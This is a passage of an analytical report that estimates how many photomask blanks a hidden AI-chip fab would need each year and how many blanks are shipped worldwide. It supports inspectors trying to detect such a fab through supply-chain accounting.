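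These numbers are not a continuous series because the survey changed how it recruited people. Siemens EDA's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* (2026) explains that the survey used industry lists through 2022, then switched in 2024 to a sample provider that screened people for relevant experience. The fall from 24 to 14.4 percent may therefore partly reflect a different group of people. Some questions in 2024 also had many missing answers. Recruitment was the same in 2026, when 320 of the 604 participants worked on custom chips, according to Siemens EDA. Five percent of 320 is 16 people, whereas the 2024 rate would have given 46, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the latest drop. Siemens EDA sells tools for catching design errors, so it has some interest in the subject looking difficult. Even at the old figure of 30 percent, most designs needed a respin.

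The survey is fairly relevant to AI chips because many participants worked on processors and AI accelerators. Siemens EDA's *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies* adds that the decline is especially pronounced among companies that used to buy chips and now design their own, including the big cloud providers. A hidden fab's design team might be similarly inexperienced.

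The number of respins to expect is less clear. Siemens EDA found that first-silicon success worsened between 2012 and 2018 while success on the second attempt improved, so one respin was enough for many designs of that period. By 2026 the overwhelming majority of respondents reported several spins before production. Frank Schirrmeister of Synopsys said in Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* that some large chipmakers plan for as many as four respins. These counts can't be converted directly into masks, because one respin may replace three masks and another all 81. The revision histories of AI chips would help, but companies mostly keep them private. For example, Nvidia changed the masks of its Blackwell processor in 2024 to improve yield but did not publish how many it replaced.

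A secret project could avoid some respins that a commercial one would need. Schirrmeister attributed 70 percent of respins to design errors that arise from changes in the specification. A project with a single customer and a narrow purpose could freeze its specification early. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) describes firmware, safety and security problems as increasingly visible contributors to respins. The owner of a hidden data center could work around many firmware problems in software, would have no outside customers to satisfy on safety, and could accept a chip that ran 20 percent slower than planned. However, mistakes in the basic logic remain a major cause of respins, and secrecy makes them harder to catch if it keeps the design team small.

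### Test vehicles for a new process

A fab that is developing a process needs masks before it has any product to print. It uses them to print test chips, which contain structures such as memory arrays, rows of transistors and long chains of vias. If a chain of a million vias conducts no current, at least one via has failed. TSMC was measuring the yield of a 5 nm test chip in 2019, before it began volume production in 2020. Levinson recalled that in earlier generations, the first attempt to prepare masks for a new test chip would crash all the computers doing the work.

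A test of complete circuits needs a full mask set. For narrower tests, the fab can print only a few layers, so testing one via level might take three to five masks. Small test structures don't need the whole exposure field, so the fab can also put many of them on the same masks. The engineers then compare the printed shapes with the intended ones, update the mask-correction software, and order new masks. Fenger described EUV mask work as an iteration loop through computation, the mask and the wafer.

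No public source seems to say how many test masks a leading-edge process needs. A fab that copied an established process exactly, with the same recipes and machines, might need no test vehicle other than its first product. A fab that adapted an existing process to different machines would probably need at least one full set of test masks. Developing a process independently could take four or more full sets a year, plus many partial ones.

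Designers may want test masks as well. Aki Fujimura of D2S said on the *Mask Complexity* panel that a startup with a new AI chip would normally prove it first on a cheaper process, such as 193 nm immersion lithography. A hidden project that did the same would need an extra set of masks, all of them optical.

### How EUV masks wear out

Optical masks last a long time because a durable pellicle keeps dust off the pattern. Many EUV masks run without a pellicle, since EUV pellicles absorb light and wear out quickly. Without one, particles land directly on the pattern and print on every wafer until somebody notices. A big AI accelerator is especially vulnerable because its mask carries a single copy of the chip, so one badly placed particle can ruin every processor. Levinson said a chipmaker would probably want a pellicle for an 800 mm² GPU, whereas memory chips have spare cells that can replace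 faulty ones.

Figures collected in Chen's *Mask Contamination* show that the rate at which particles land on masks has varied widely. The memory maker SK hynix reported as many as one new particle a day in 2015, ASML was aiming for one per 10,000 wafers in 2019, and Micron assumed one per 20,000 wafers in 2025. By 2020, TSMC had reduced the number from hundreds per 10,000 wafers to single digits by analyzing the particles, tracing them to their sources and using a dry cleaning method instead of water and chemicals.

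Cleaning removes the particles but gradually damages the mask. A ruthenium film two or three nanometers thick protects the mirror's silicon and molybdenum. During cleaning, oxygen can pass through this film and turn the silicon beneath into silicon dioxide. The oxide takes up more room than the silicon did, so the ruthenium peels off (Dattilo, 2015). Dattilo writes that earlier tests had shown such damage after only a few cleanings. Chen cites TSMC research that found the same kind of peeling in areas without absorber.

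Cleaning can also damage the absorber. According to Chen, Samsung found in 2015 that a standard mixture of sulfuric acid and peroxide could change the width of absorber lines after as few as ten cleanings. In its 2025 study, Micron detected changes in the width and profile of one newer absorber after a single cleaning. After ten, some vulnerable shapes had become much less tolerant of small errors in focus and exposure. The Samsung and Micron results fall well short of an older goal. In *Ruthenium Capping Layer Preservation for 100X Clean Through pH Driven Effects*, the equipment maker SUSS expected a mask without a pellicle to withstand up to 100 cleanings.

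Chen estimates the lifetime of an EUV mask from the recent numbers. If a mask is cleaned every 20,000 wafers and can be cleaned ten times, it lasts for 200,000 wafers. A busy scanner processes 20,000 wafers in about two weeks, so the mask lasts about 20 weeks. Chen rounds this to two replacements a year, though 52 ÷ 20 is 2.6. Citing Scheid, he expects an optical mask to last five times as long as an EUV mask, which would be a million wafers.

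That replacement rate applies to a huge fab that uses one mask almost continuously. A hidden fab would probably be much smaller. If it processed 5,000 wafers a month, all with the same design, each mask would print 60,000 wafers a year and last more than three years. At 1,000 wafers a month, each mask would last over 16 years, far longer than anyone would want to make the same chip. Wear would so add almost nothing to the fab's demand for blanks, unless its scanner were as dirty as early scanners were.

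Jones's 2018 cost model assumes 10,000 exposures per mask, which suggests a much shorter mask life. He presumably counts each wafer as one exposure, because 10,000 individual fields would cover fewer than 200 wafers. But the assumption is weak evidence about physical wear, because it serves to spread the cost of a mask over the wafers it prints, and many commercial designs go out of production long before their masks wear out.

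TSMC was more optimistic than Chen. *TSMC Manufacturing Update* (Frumusanu, 2021) reported the company's forecast that its EUV masks would come to last about as long as optical masks that year. Russell and Levinson, by contrast, were still describing EUV masks as short-lived in 2025. Both views may be right, since Micron does without pellicles, while Frumusanu writes that TSMC had used its own pellicle since 2019. TSMC has also said that its dry cleaning makes its masks last longer. *Expert Panel Sees History Of Continuous Photomask Innovations* (Semiconductor Engineering, 2025) reports that 57 percent of industry experts surveyed in 2025 thought pellicles would lengthen the life of an EUV mask by up to three times.

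### Spare copies

Russell said that Micron needs duplicate masks to keep its scanners running while it inspects or cleans the originals. Levinson said that the number of EUV masks is growing partly because fabs need several copies of a mask so that they can clean and requalify them.

Duplicates also protect against accidents. In the 2017 eBeam survey, a critical mask for the 7 to 10 nm generations took nearly 12 days from order to delivery. If a fab had only one copy of each mask and one broke, it would have to stop work on that layer for about that long, and wafers would pile up.

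A small hidden fab could accept more interruptions than Micron can. If its scanner is busy only half the time, a day of cleaning has little effect on output. But its owner might worry about losing access to blanks and make spares of every mask while it still could. Waiting until the design had settled would save blanks, because a respin may make existing spares useless along with the originals.

### Values for the estimate

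The low-demand column assumes an experienced mask shop and an established process, the middle column a competent newcomer, and the high-demand column a newcomer that struggles. Respins and test vehicles are measured in set-equivalents, and the respin values are per new design.

| Factor | Low demand | Middle | High demand | New shop working in secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optical mask yield | 94% | 90% | 75% | Worse |
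| EUV mask yield | 91% | 74% | 50% | Much worse |
| Test blanks, as an addition to production | 5% | 10% | 30% | Worse |
| Respins per design | 0.4 | 1.4 | 4 | Could go either way |
| Test vehicles per year | 0 | 1 | 4 | Worse |
| Wafers per EUV mask | 2,000,000 | 200,000 | 50,000 | Worse, but matters little at low output |
| Wafers per optical mask | 10,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 250,000 | About the same |
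| Spares per EUV mask | 0 | 1 | 2 | Probably worse |
| Spares per optical mask | 0 | 0 | 1 | Probably worse |

The low-demand respin value assumes one metal-only respin, the middle value assumes one full and one metal-only respin, and the high-demand value assumes four full respins. For EUV mask lifetimes, the low-demand value combines a cleaning every 20,000 wafers with the old goal of 100 cleanings, the middle value is Chen's, and the high-demand value assumes five cleanings at intervals of 10,000 wafers. The optical mask lifetimes are five times as long. The values for test blanks, test vehicles and spares are judgments, as are the yields of 90, 75 and 50 percent.

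An EUV yield of 50 percent seems reasonable for a secret shop, since the established makers achieved only 72 percent in 2018. The shop would start with less experience and would have trouble hiring experienced people. Brian Grenon of the repair-tool maker Rave estimated around 2016 that the number of reasonably good mask shops had fallen from 120 to about 15 in ten years. Chan-Uk Jeon, who used to run Samsung's mask development, said in 2025 that captive shops make most EUV masks, so most of the people who know how to make them work for a few large chipmakers. The secret shop might also be unable to call in a toolmaker's engineers when a machine broke down, or ask a blank supplier for better plates, without attracting attention.

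Many of these extra losses would come in the shop's first year or two, when it would be setting up its machines and making test vehicles and its yield would be lowest. Its demand for blanks could therefore peak before the fab produced any useful chips.

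## A hidden fab's yearly demand for blanks

A hidden fab with two AI chip designs in production and a normal amount of development work would use roughly 400 blanks a year, about 100 of them for EUV. A fab with a single settled design might use fewer than 100, and one still developing its process might use well over 1,000. The number of chips a fab makes has almost no effect on the total.

### The formula

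For each type of blank, a year's demand is

blanks = (set-equivalents × masks per set + spares) ÷ mask yield

This is the earlier formula, B = M × R ÷ Y, with M × R written out. Set-equivalents are the sum of the year's new designs, test vehicles and respins. Masks per set counts only masks of the type in question, so the reference set of 81 counts as 14 for EUV and 67 for optical. The formula omits replacements for worn masks and the plates that a mask shop uses to tune its machines. Both appear below where they make a difference.

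### Three illustrative cases

The three cases are illustrations chosen to cover a wide range of possible fabs. Their EUV yields of 90, 80 and 70 percent roughly span what established mask makers reported between 2018 and 2020.

The small fab processes 1,000 wafers a month, all with one settled design. It needs one reference set and keeps no spares. Its mask shop performs as well as an established one, with yields of 90 percent for EUV and 95 percent for optical masks:

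EUV: 14 ÷ 0.90 = about 16 blanks

Optical: 67 ÷ 0.95 = about 71 blanks

This is close to the minimum for a 5 nm process, since even a mask shop that made no defective masks would need 81 blanks. The fab would also need to buy them only once, because at 12,000 wafers a year the masks would outlast the design. In its second year it could run at full output without buying any blanks, so an inspector who started counting then would find none missing.

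The middle fab has two products and one test vehicle, and during the year it replaces half the masks of each product. That makes 2 + 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 4 set-equivalents. It keeps a spare copy of each product's EUV masks, and its yields are 80 and 93 percent:

EUV: (4 × 14 + 2 × 14) ÷ 0.80 = 105 blanks

Optical: 4 × 67 ÷ 0.93 = about 288 blanks

The hidden fab processes 5,000 wafers a month, somewhat fewer than were forecast for China's main AI chip program in 2025. Wccftech's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC's Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%* cites a bank forecast that SMIC would make 7,000 a month that year, mostly for Huawei's Ascend AI chips.

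The large fab processes 20,000 wafers a month while still developing its process. It gets through 12 set-equivalents in the year, which might be four products, four test vehicles and eight half-set respins. Each set has 90 masks, 25 of them EUV, as a 3 nm process might need. The fab also makes two spare EUV sets, and its yields are 70 and 90 percent:

EUV: (12 × 25 + 2 × 25) ÷ 0.70 = 500 blanks

Optical: 12 × 65 ÷ 0.90 = about 867 blanks

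| | Small | Middle | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers per month | 1,000 | 5,000 | 20,000 |
| Set-equivalents | 1 | 4 | 12 |
| Masks per set (EUV + optical) | 14 + 67 | 14 + 67 | 25 + 65 |
| Spare EUV sets | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| EUV / optical yield | 90% / 95% | 80% / 93% | 70% / 90% |
| **EUV blanks** | 16 | 105 | 500 |
| **Optical blanks** | 71 | 288 | 867 |
| **All blanks** | 87 | 393 | 1,367 |

It is hard to imagine anyone hiding the large fab. Its 240,000 wafers a year would be about a quarter of the capacity of TSMC's Fab 18, which has six buildings and can make more than a million wafers a year, according to AnandTech's *TSMC Expects 5nm to be 11% of 2020 Wafer Production (sub 16nm)*. The estimates in *Methodology*, the research group Epoch AI's explanation of how it tracks AI chip production, add up to about 3.8 million wafers worldwide at 3 and 5 nm in 2025. The large fab's output would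 equal 6 percent of that, while Nvidia used about 7 percent. The case is mainly useful as an upper limit, or to show how much development work a smaller fab might have to do.

### From wafers to AI chips

The number of working chips depends on how many dies fit on a wafer and how many survive manufacturing and packaging:

chips = wafers × dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield

About 60 large dies fit on a wafer. For Nvidia's B200, which joins two dies of about 800 mm² each, Epoch AI models a die yield of 40 to 70 percent, with 60 percent most likely, and a packaging yield of 65 to 95 percent. At the midpoint packaging yield of 80 percent, a wafer provides 60 × 0.60 × 0.80, or about 30, usable dies. The low ends of both ranges give 16 usable dies, and the high ends give 40.

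Defect rates support these die yields. If defects land at random, the share of dies with none is

die yield = e^(−defects per cm² × die area in cm²)

In 2020, TSMC's 5 nm process had 0.10 to 0.11 defects per square centimeter, according to AnandTech. An 800 mm² die would therefore have averaged about 0.84 defects, and 43 percent of dies would have had none. The process has improved since then. Tom's Hardware's *Spitballing Nvidia's RTX 5090 GPU die manufacturing costs* assumes 0.05 defects per square centimeter and calculates that a wafer holds 47 flawless copies of a large Nvidia graphics processor and 21 flawed ones. Some of the flawed dies are still usable because a chipmaker can switch off the faulty parts, and a hidden fab would have strong reason to do this too.

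At 30 dies a wafer, the small fab would make 360,000 AI dies a year, the middle fab 1.8 million and the large fab 7.2 million. An H100 contains one such die, so for the small and middle fabs these are also rough counts of H100-equivalents. Even the small fab's output would be very large for a secret program, at about 40 percent of the 880,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

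The small fab would also make more chips than its owner could easily hide. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out actively concealed data centers of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal. The small fab could fill one at the upper end in a little over three months. A fab making only 280 wafers a month could do it in a year and would still need the same 87 blanks.

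These outputs assume that the fab can get enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which may be harder than making the processors. Epoch AI calls HBM the key bottleneck in Huawei's production and estimates that only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million Ascend chips Huawei will make in 2026 will use Chinese-made HBM. A memory shortage would reduce the number of chips a hidden fab could finish, but not the number of masks it needs.

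A newcomer would probably also get fewer good dies from each wafer. Epoch AI calculates that a process that yields 70 percent on a 137 mm² phone chip would yield only 12 percent on an 800 mm² die, or about seven good dies a wafer. Smaller dies would raise the yield. Huawei went from two dies of about 665 mm² in its 2025 chip to two of about 400 mm² in its 2026 chip, and Epoch AI thinks yield was the likely reason. At the same defect rate, a 400 mm² die would yield 35 percent. About 137 fit on a wafer, so 48 would be good, equal in area to 24 of the 800 mm² dies. If the two dies in each package are identical, a fab can more than triple its output this way without using another blank.

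### Why output barely matters

In the three cases, blanks seem to rise with output. The large fab processes 20 times as many wafers as the small one and uses about 16 times as many blanks. But it also makes and revises many more designs, and that accounts for nearly all of the difference, as becomes clear when the two fabs swap their wafer volumes:

| | 1,000 wafers a month (360,000 dies a year) | 20,000 wafers a month (7.2 million dies a year) |
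|---|---|---|
| One settled design, as in the small case | 87 blanks | 102 blanks |
| Twelve set-equivalents, as in the large case | 1,367 blanks | 1,367 blanks |

If the fab makes a single design, increasing its output 20-fold adds only 15 blanks. These replace worn EUV masks, because the fab would print 240,000 wafers a year, slightly more than the 200,000 that Chen's figures suggest an EUV mask can print. The fab would not need the extra blanks if EUV masks lasted as long as optical ones, which Frumusanu reports that TSMC forecast. The large fab makes several products, so each of its masks prints fewer wafers, and its spares would cover any that wore out.

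A single copy of each mask could also keep up with production. Cutress puts the speed of an EUV scanner at 175 wafers an hour and an optical scanner at 300. At those speeds, an EUV mask would need less than six hours a month in a scanner to print 1,000 wafers, and less than five days to print 20,000. Scanners are slower on average because they stop for maintenance and mask changes, but the month leaves plenty of time for these stops.

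Unlike blanks, scanners are needed in greater numbers as a fab processes more wafers. At the pace Chen assumes for a busy machine, 20,000 wafers in about two weeks, the small fab would need one EUV scanner, the middle fab two and the large fab about a dozen. Inspectors can therefore get some idea of how many chips a fab can make from its scanner purchases, and of how much design and development work it is doing from its blanks. The settled design at high volume gives about 70,000 dies per blank, while the large fab's development program at low volume gives about 260. Because this ratio varies so much, a count of missing blanks could help inspectors detect a hidden fab, but they would learn very little from it about how many chips the fab had made.

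### Which inputs matter most

The next table changes one input of the middle case at a time. Most of the values tried are the low-demand and high-demand estimates for mask shops and design teams. The unchanged middle case needs 105 EUV and 288 optical blanks.

| Input | Middle case | Values tried | EUV blanks | Optical blanks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respins per product, in set-equivalents | 0.5 | 0.4 to 4 | 102–228 | 274–792 |
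| Products | 2 | 1 to 4 | 61–193 | 180–504 |
| Test vehicles | 1 | 0 to 4 | 88–158 | 216–504 |
| Spares of each product's optical masks | 0 | 0 to 1 | 105 | 288–432 |
| Plates for tuning machines | none | 5% to 30% extra | 110–137 | 303–375 |
| Masks per set | 81 (14 EUV) | 70 (15 EUV) to 89 (14 EUV) | 105–113 | 237–323 |
| EUV yield | 80% | 91% to 50% | 92–168 | 288 |
| Optical yield | 93% | 94% to 75% | 105 | 285–357 |
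| Spares of each product's EUV masks | 1 | 0 to 2 | 70–140 | 288 |
| Wafers per month | 5,000 | 1,000 to 20,000 | 105 | 288 |

The number of designs and revisions affects the total most. Analysts disagree over the number of masks per set, but this changes the total only modestly. Jones's SemiWiki estimate of 70 masks would reduce it by 11 percent, and Nvidia's figure of 89 would raise it by 9 percent. For EUV blanks alone, the yield and the number of spares matter about as much as test vehicles do. If the yield fell to 50 percent, the fab would need 168 EUV blanks instead of 105.

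The number of respins has the widest range, but four full respins would hardly fit into a year. A 5 nm wafer spends about three and a half months in the fab, so designers who waited for the results of each revision before ordering the next would need about 14 months for four. Metal-only respins, which replace only wiring masks, would be faster on held-back wafers and would raise the share of EUV blanks. If both of the middle fab's respins were metal-only and replaced all the wiring masks, the fab would need about 113 EUV and 259 optical blanks.

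Changing one input at a time understates the uncertainty, because an inexperienced team would probably have low yields, many respins and extra test vehicles all at once. The ranges below keep two products but change all the mask shop and design team estimates together:

| Two products, 5,000 wafers a month | EUV blanks | Optical blanks |
|---|---|---|
| All low-demand estimates | 45 | 210 |
| Middle case | 105 | 288 |
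| All estimates for a competent newcomer | 162 | 475 |
| All high-demand estimates | 655 | 1,858 |

The middle case is therefore somewhat optimistic. A competent newcomer would need about 60 percent more blanks, mainly because it would have 1.4 respins per product instead of 0.5. This is only a weak reason to change the case, since both respin figures are judgments and one chip's revisions may be spread over two years. Still, 105 EUV blanks is more likely too low than too high for a fab that is still learning. The high-demand total is larger than even the large fab's, though the high-demand fab processes only a quarter as many wafers. That total is an extreme, since it combines every kind of trouble and fits all the respins into one year.

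### The middle case without EUV

With the optical-only 5 nm process, which takes 115 masks, the middle case becomes

4 × 115 ÷ 0.93 = about 495 optical blanks

This is 207 more optical blanks than the same fab would use with EUV, or about two for every EUV blank it no longer needs. The total rises by only a quarter, from 393 to 495, because each EUV mask would have used several blanks, counting spares and scrap. If the process took 100 masks, the low end of the published estimates, the total would be 430.

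A 7 nm process would need fewer blanks than the 5 nm process with EUV. At 87 masks per set, the fab would use about 374 blanks, all of them optical. Published mask counts run from Jones's 78 to 95, the top of Cutress's range, which gives 335 to 409 blanks. But according to Cutress, TSMC fits about 96 million transistors into a square millimeter at 7 nm, compared with 177 million at 5 nm, so the 7 nm fab would need almost twice as much silicon for the same number of transistors. It could make up the difference by running more wafers through the same masks.

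Huawei's Ascend 950 suggests what such a fab could achieve. SMIC makes the chip's two 400 mm² dies without EUV, and Epoch AI puts its computing performance at roughly half that of an H100. At the yields in the earlier example, and with 80 percent of packages working, 60,000 wafers a year would give about 1.15 million such chips, equivalent to nearly 600,000 H100s. A hidden fab could reach that output without buying any EUV blanks, if it could get the memory.

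## How many blanks the world ships each year

Suppliers probably ship between 700,000 and 1.2 million mask blanks for chips a year, of which perhaps 20,000 are EUV blanks. Both figures are estimates, since no maker or trade body appears to publish a current count. The estimate for all blanks starts from surveys that last counted finished masks in 2020. The EUV estimate is based mainly on one large chipmaker's reported use of blanks, with the suppliers' sales as a rough check.

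### Working back from finished masks

Every finished mask has used up at least one blank. The eBeam Initiative's surveys, the source of the mask yields in the demand estimate, also asked mask makers how many masks they had produced. In the survey for July 2018 to June 2019, 11 companies reported 599,536 masks, of which 2,789 were for EUV, according to Semiconductor Engineering. Ten companies reported 558,834 masks for the following year. At the overall yield of 94 percent from the earlier surveys, those ten companies used

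558,834 ÷ 0.94 = about 595,000 blanks

The result depends little on the yield. At 90 percent it would be 621,000. For EUV, only the 2019 survey offers both a count and a yield:

2,789 ÷ 0.74 = about 3,800 EUV blanks

The drop of nearly 41,000 masks between the two surveys probably doesn't mean the industry shrank, because one fewer company took part in 2020 and the average per company rose slightly, from about 54,500 masks to 55,900.

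Because the participants were anonymous, outsiders cannot list who was missing. Grenon's estimate of about 15 reasonably good mask shops around 2016 suggests that ten or eleven companies could cover most of the capable ones. But many other shops make coarse masks for older processes, and the survey may have missed a lot of them. The EUV masks counted would make about 200 sets of 14, a large number for a year when TSMC had not yet begun volume production at 5 nm. At least one of the big EUV chipmakers therefore probably took part, though not necessarily all of them.

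The age of the count matters more than the yield, because output can change a lot in a year. *2018 mask makers' survey conducted by the eBeam Initiative* (2018) found that the same ten makers reported 27 percent more masks than the year before. There seems to be no free public count after 2020. SEMI, the chip industry's trade association, sells a photomask report with a worldwide forecast of unit demand by type of lithography. An appendix lists the assumptions of a "demand-side" model, so the forecast is probably at least partly a calculation rather than a count of plates. An inspectorate could still buy the report and compare the forecast with what suppliers declare.

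Sales figures from merchant mask shops would not fill the gap for EUV, because they exclude masks that chipmakers make themselves. Wang (2026), in *AI boom drives photomask outsourcing despite IP fears, Tekscend says*, reports that chipmakers are sending more of their conventional masks to outside shops because AI demand has strained their own capacity, but are keeping their most advanced EUV masks in-house.

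A rough total for 2026 has to account for makers outside the survey, the plates shops use to tune their machines, and six years of growth. The allowance for tuning plates is based on the range for an established shop, and the other two allowances are guesses.

| Adjustment to the 595,000 blanks of 2020 | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makers outside the survey | +10% | +25% | +40% |
| Plates for tuning machines | +5% | +7.5% | +10% |
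| Growth per year, 2020 to 2026 | 0% | 2.5% | 5% |
| **All chip mask blanks in 2026** | 690,000 | 930,000 | 1,230,000 |

Most of these plates have little to do with advanced chips. Standard electron-beam writers, the tools for finer patterns, made only about 180,000 of the masks in the 2019 survey, which would have required about 190,000 blanks at the overall yield. If inspectors could separate the better grades of optical blank from the cheap ones, they would have far fewer blanks to account for. They could not ignore the cheap grades entirely, because a leading-edge mask set also contains many coarse masks.

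A much larger figure, 306,500 square meters of mask blanks in 2025, also appears in market research. A six-inch plate covers 0.0232 square meters, so that is about 13 million plates, more than ten times the highest estimate in the table. Most of the area must be blanks for display masks, which are far larger than the plates used for chips. Counting it all as chip blanks would make a diversion seem much less visible than it would be.

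### The companies that make blanks

The revenue method starts with the makers, and very few companies make EUV blanks. "Currently, only Japanese companies manufacture EUV blanks," according to HOYA's *FAQs Related to Q3 FY25 Results* (2026), a set of answers to investors. HOYA has 70 to 75 percent of the EUV blank market and AGC has 20 to 25 percent, according to industry estimates in Eastmoney's *空白掩膜版供需矛盾凸显* (2026), a Chinese news story that draws on Korean press reports. The brokerage analysts Lee and Kim (2025) also put HOYA's share above 70 percent in *근거 있는 자신감*.

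Samsung used to buy about 80 percent of its EUV blanks from HOYA and 20 percent from AGC. HOYA's share of those purchases has since risen above 90 percent, which Eastmoney attributes to quality problems at AGC and changes in specifications, among other causes.

Several estimates rank HOYA as the leading supplier of EUV mask blanks. The public summary of *Global EUV Litho Mask Blank Market Analysis and Forecast 2026-2032* instead describes AGC as the world's top seller for several years running. That ranking deserves little weight because the summary is an unfinished template that gives worldwide sales as "XX (k units)".

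The Korean company S&S Tech is the closest to becoming a third commercial supplier of EUV blanks. It opened a plant for EUV products in Yongin in October 2025, according to its *Investors Relations Y2026* (2026). In November 2026 Samsung was still evaluating its blanks. The main properties of their films met the requirements, Eastmoney reports, but S&S Tech still had to reduce particles. Lee and Kim had forecast EUV blank sales of 15 to 20 billion won for 2026, or about $11 million to $14 million at 1,400 won to the dollar. At $30,000 to $100,000 per blank, that would be roughly 110 to 480 blanks. Actual sales were probably lower, because Samsung had not finished its evaluation by November.

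More companies make optical blanks, including HOYA, S&S Tech and Shin-Etsu Chemical of Japan. It is hard to estimate how many chip blanks they sell from their revenue, because they often combine it with revenue from other products. S&S Tech reports 2025 sales of 243 billion won for its whole business, which includes both chip and display blanks. Lee and Kim estimated that display blanks would bring in about 160 billion won of that year's sales and chip blanks about 80 billion.

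HOYA's *A 10-Minute Synopsis of the Integrated Report 2026* (2026) gives revenue of 354.8 billion yen for its information technology business in the year to March 2026, or about $2.4 billion at 150 yen to the dollar. That figure combines even more products, including glass disks for hard drives, lenses, masks for displays and both kinds of chip blank, so it is only a very loose upper limit on HOYA's EUV blank sales.

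### How far to trust the market reports

Several firms sell estimates of the EUV blank market, and judging by their public summaries, these estimates differ by a factor of four.

The clearest warning about these estimates is that one firm more than doubled its own figure for 2024. QYResearch's *EUV Mask Blanks* put that year's market at $259 million, and the new edition issued in August 2025, QYResearch's *EUV Mask Blanks* (2025), put it at $592 million. The increase varied by region. The figure for Asia and the Pacific rose from $186 million to $477 million, while North America's rose from $55 million to $86 million. The older edition had forecast a world market of $610 million in 2031, only slightly more than the newer edition's figure for 2024.

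Other summaries give both higher and lower figures. Global Info Research's *Global EUV Mask Blanks Market 2024 by Manufacturers, Regions, Type and Application* (2024) puts the market at $187 million in 2023, and DIResearch's *Global EUV Mask Blanks Competitive Landscape Professional Research Report 2025* (2025) puts it at $317 million in 2025. *Global EUV Mask Blanks Supply, Demand and Key Producers, 2026-2032* forecasts $1,529 million in 2032. Lee (2023), in *준비가 가장 잘된 국내 EUV 소재 업체*, a report on S&S Tech for the stockbroker SK Securities, estimated 240 billion won for 2022 and made the highest forecast for 2025, 1.4 trillion won.

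These figures are for different years, so the table adjusts each one to 2025 using its source's own growth rate. It converts Lee's forecast at about 1,320 won to the dollar, the exchange rate when he wrote.

| Source | Published | Original figure | Value for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Info Research | January 2024 | $187 million in 2023 | $250 million |
| QYResearch, older edition | – | $259 million in 2024 | $300 million |
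| DIResearch | June 2025 | $317 million in 2025 | $320 million |
| QYResearch, newer edition | August 2025 | $592 million in 2024 | $680 million |
| *Supply, Demand and Key Producers* | – | $1,529 million in 2032 | $700 million |
| Lee | April 2023 | 1.4 trillion won in 2025 | $1,060 million |

Agreement between two of these numbers is weaker evidence than it seems, because the reports may share their sources. Three summaries, the one from Global Info Research and those for *Supply, Demand and Key Producers* and *Global EUV Mask Blanks Market Research Report 2026(Status and Outlook)*, contain nearly the same sentence stating that HOYA and AGC are the only suppliers able to deliver commercially.

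AGC's sales target provides a partial check on these estimates. AGC (2023) aimed for EUV blank sales of more than 40 billion yen by 2025. If it reached 40 billion with 20 to 25 percent of the market, the market was worth 160 to 200 billion yen, or about $1.1 billion to $1.3 billion. That would support Lee's forecast and mean that every market research figure is too low. But 40 billion yen was only a target, and AGC has since lost share at Samsung. If AGC sold half as much, the market would be $530 million to $670 million, close to the figure in the newer QYResearch edition. In either case, the estimates of around $300 million look too low, since they imply that AGC sold no more than about 12 billion yen of blanks.

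### From revenue to blanks

Turning sales into plates takes one division:

blanks = revenue ÷ average price per blank

There seems to be no public price for an EUV blank. If the average is between $30,000 and $100,000, the newer QYResearch figure gives

$592 million ÷ $100,000 = about 5,900 blanks

$592 million ÷ $30,000 = about 19,700 blanks

The older edition's $259 million would give 2,600 to 8,600 blanks. Depending on the edition and the price, the estimate for world shipments of EUV blanks in 2024 runs from 2,600 to 19,700, a range too wide to be of much use to an inspector.

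The price of finished masks sets a rough upper limit on the price of blanks. Lee puts an EUV mask at about 100 million won, or $76,000 at the time. At an EUV yield of 91 percent, a shop uses 1.1 blanks for each good mask, so it would lose money if a blank cost more than $69,000, even with no other costs. The newer QYResearch figure would then imply at least 8,600 blanks. However, Lee gives only a round number for the mask price, and an elaborate mask for a leading-edge processor may well cost much more than the average.

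Cost models don't supply the missing price. In *Analyzing EUV Mask Costs*, Lercel and Kasprowicz (2017) varied seven inputs to a model of mask production as chipmakers were preparing to use EUV in volume. The price of the blank and the number of masks a shop delivered affected the result more than twice as much as any of the other five inputs. But Lercel and Kasprowicz, who worked for ASML and the mask maker Photronics, published only ratios. They concluded that an EUV mask should cost no more than about three times as much as an advanced optical one.

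The price is also hard to work out from the cost of making a blank. Lee and Kim estimate that HOYA's operating margin on EUV blanks is above 70 percent, assuming a margin of 30 percent on its optical blanks. At a margin that high, the price depends mostly on what customers will pay for a product with one dominant supplier, and a new competitor could lower it without changing the number of blanks shipped.

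A shift in the mix of products can also change the average price. HOYA's *FAQs Related to Q2 FY25 Results* (2025) attributes some of the company's new business to high-end EUV products such as blanks for phase-shift masks. If those blanks cost more than ordinary ones, revenue will grow faster than the number of blanks shipped.

A year's sales can also differ from the number of blanks that mask shops used, because customers build up and draw down stockpiles. HOYA's *Information Technology Domain* reports that sales of chip mask blanks rose 35 percent in the year to March 2025, after customers had worked through excess inventory the year before. Part of that increase must have been customers returning to normal purchases.

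### What Samsung's use implies

A figure from one customer narrows the range more than any of the market reports. Eastmoney reports that Samsung will use about 5,500 EUV blanks in 2026, and that its internal simulations show use growing by about 25 percent a year for the next three years. At that rate, Samsung would need about 10,700 in 2029. The evidence is secondhand, since Eastmoney is relaying what Korean media heard from people in the industry, but it counts blanks directly, so using it doesn't require guessing their price.

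The number is plausible for a company of Samsung's size. At 1.1 blanks per mask, that many blanks would make about 5,000 masks. Samsung's 2 nm process takes 25 to 27 EUV masks per design, and its 4 nm process takes 15 or 16. Five thousand masks would make about 190 EUV sets at 2 nm, which seems too many for new designs alone. Many of the blanks presumably become test masks, spares and replacements for worn masks, particularly in memory production, where Samsung prints the same few designs on a very large number of wafers. Its current memory processes take four to seven EUV masks, and the next one, due in the second half of 2027, will take about ten.

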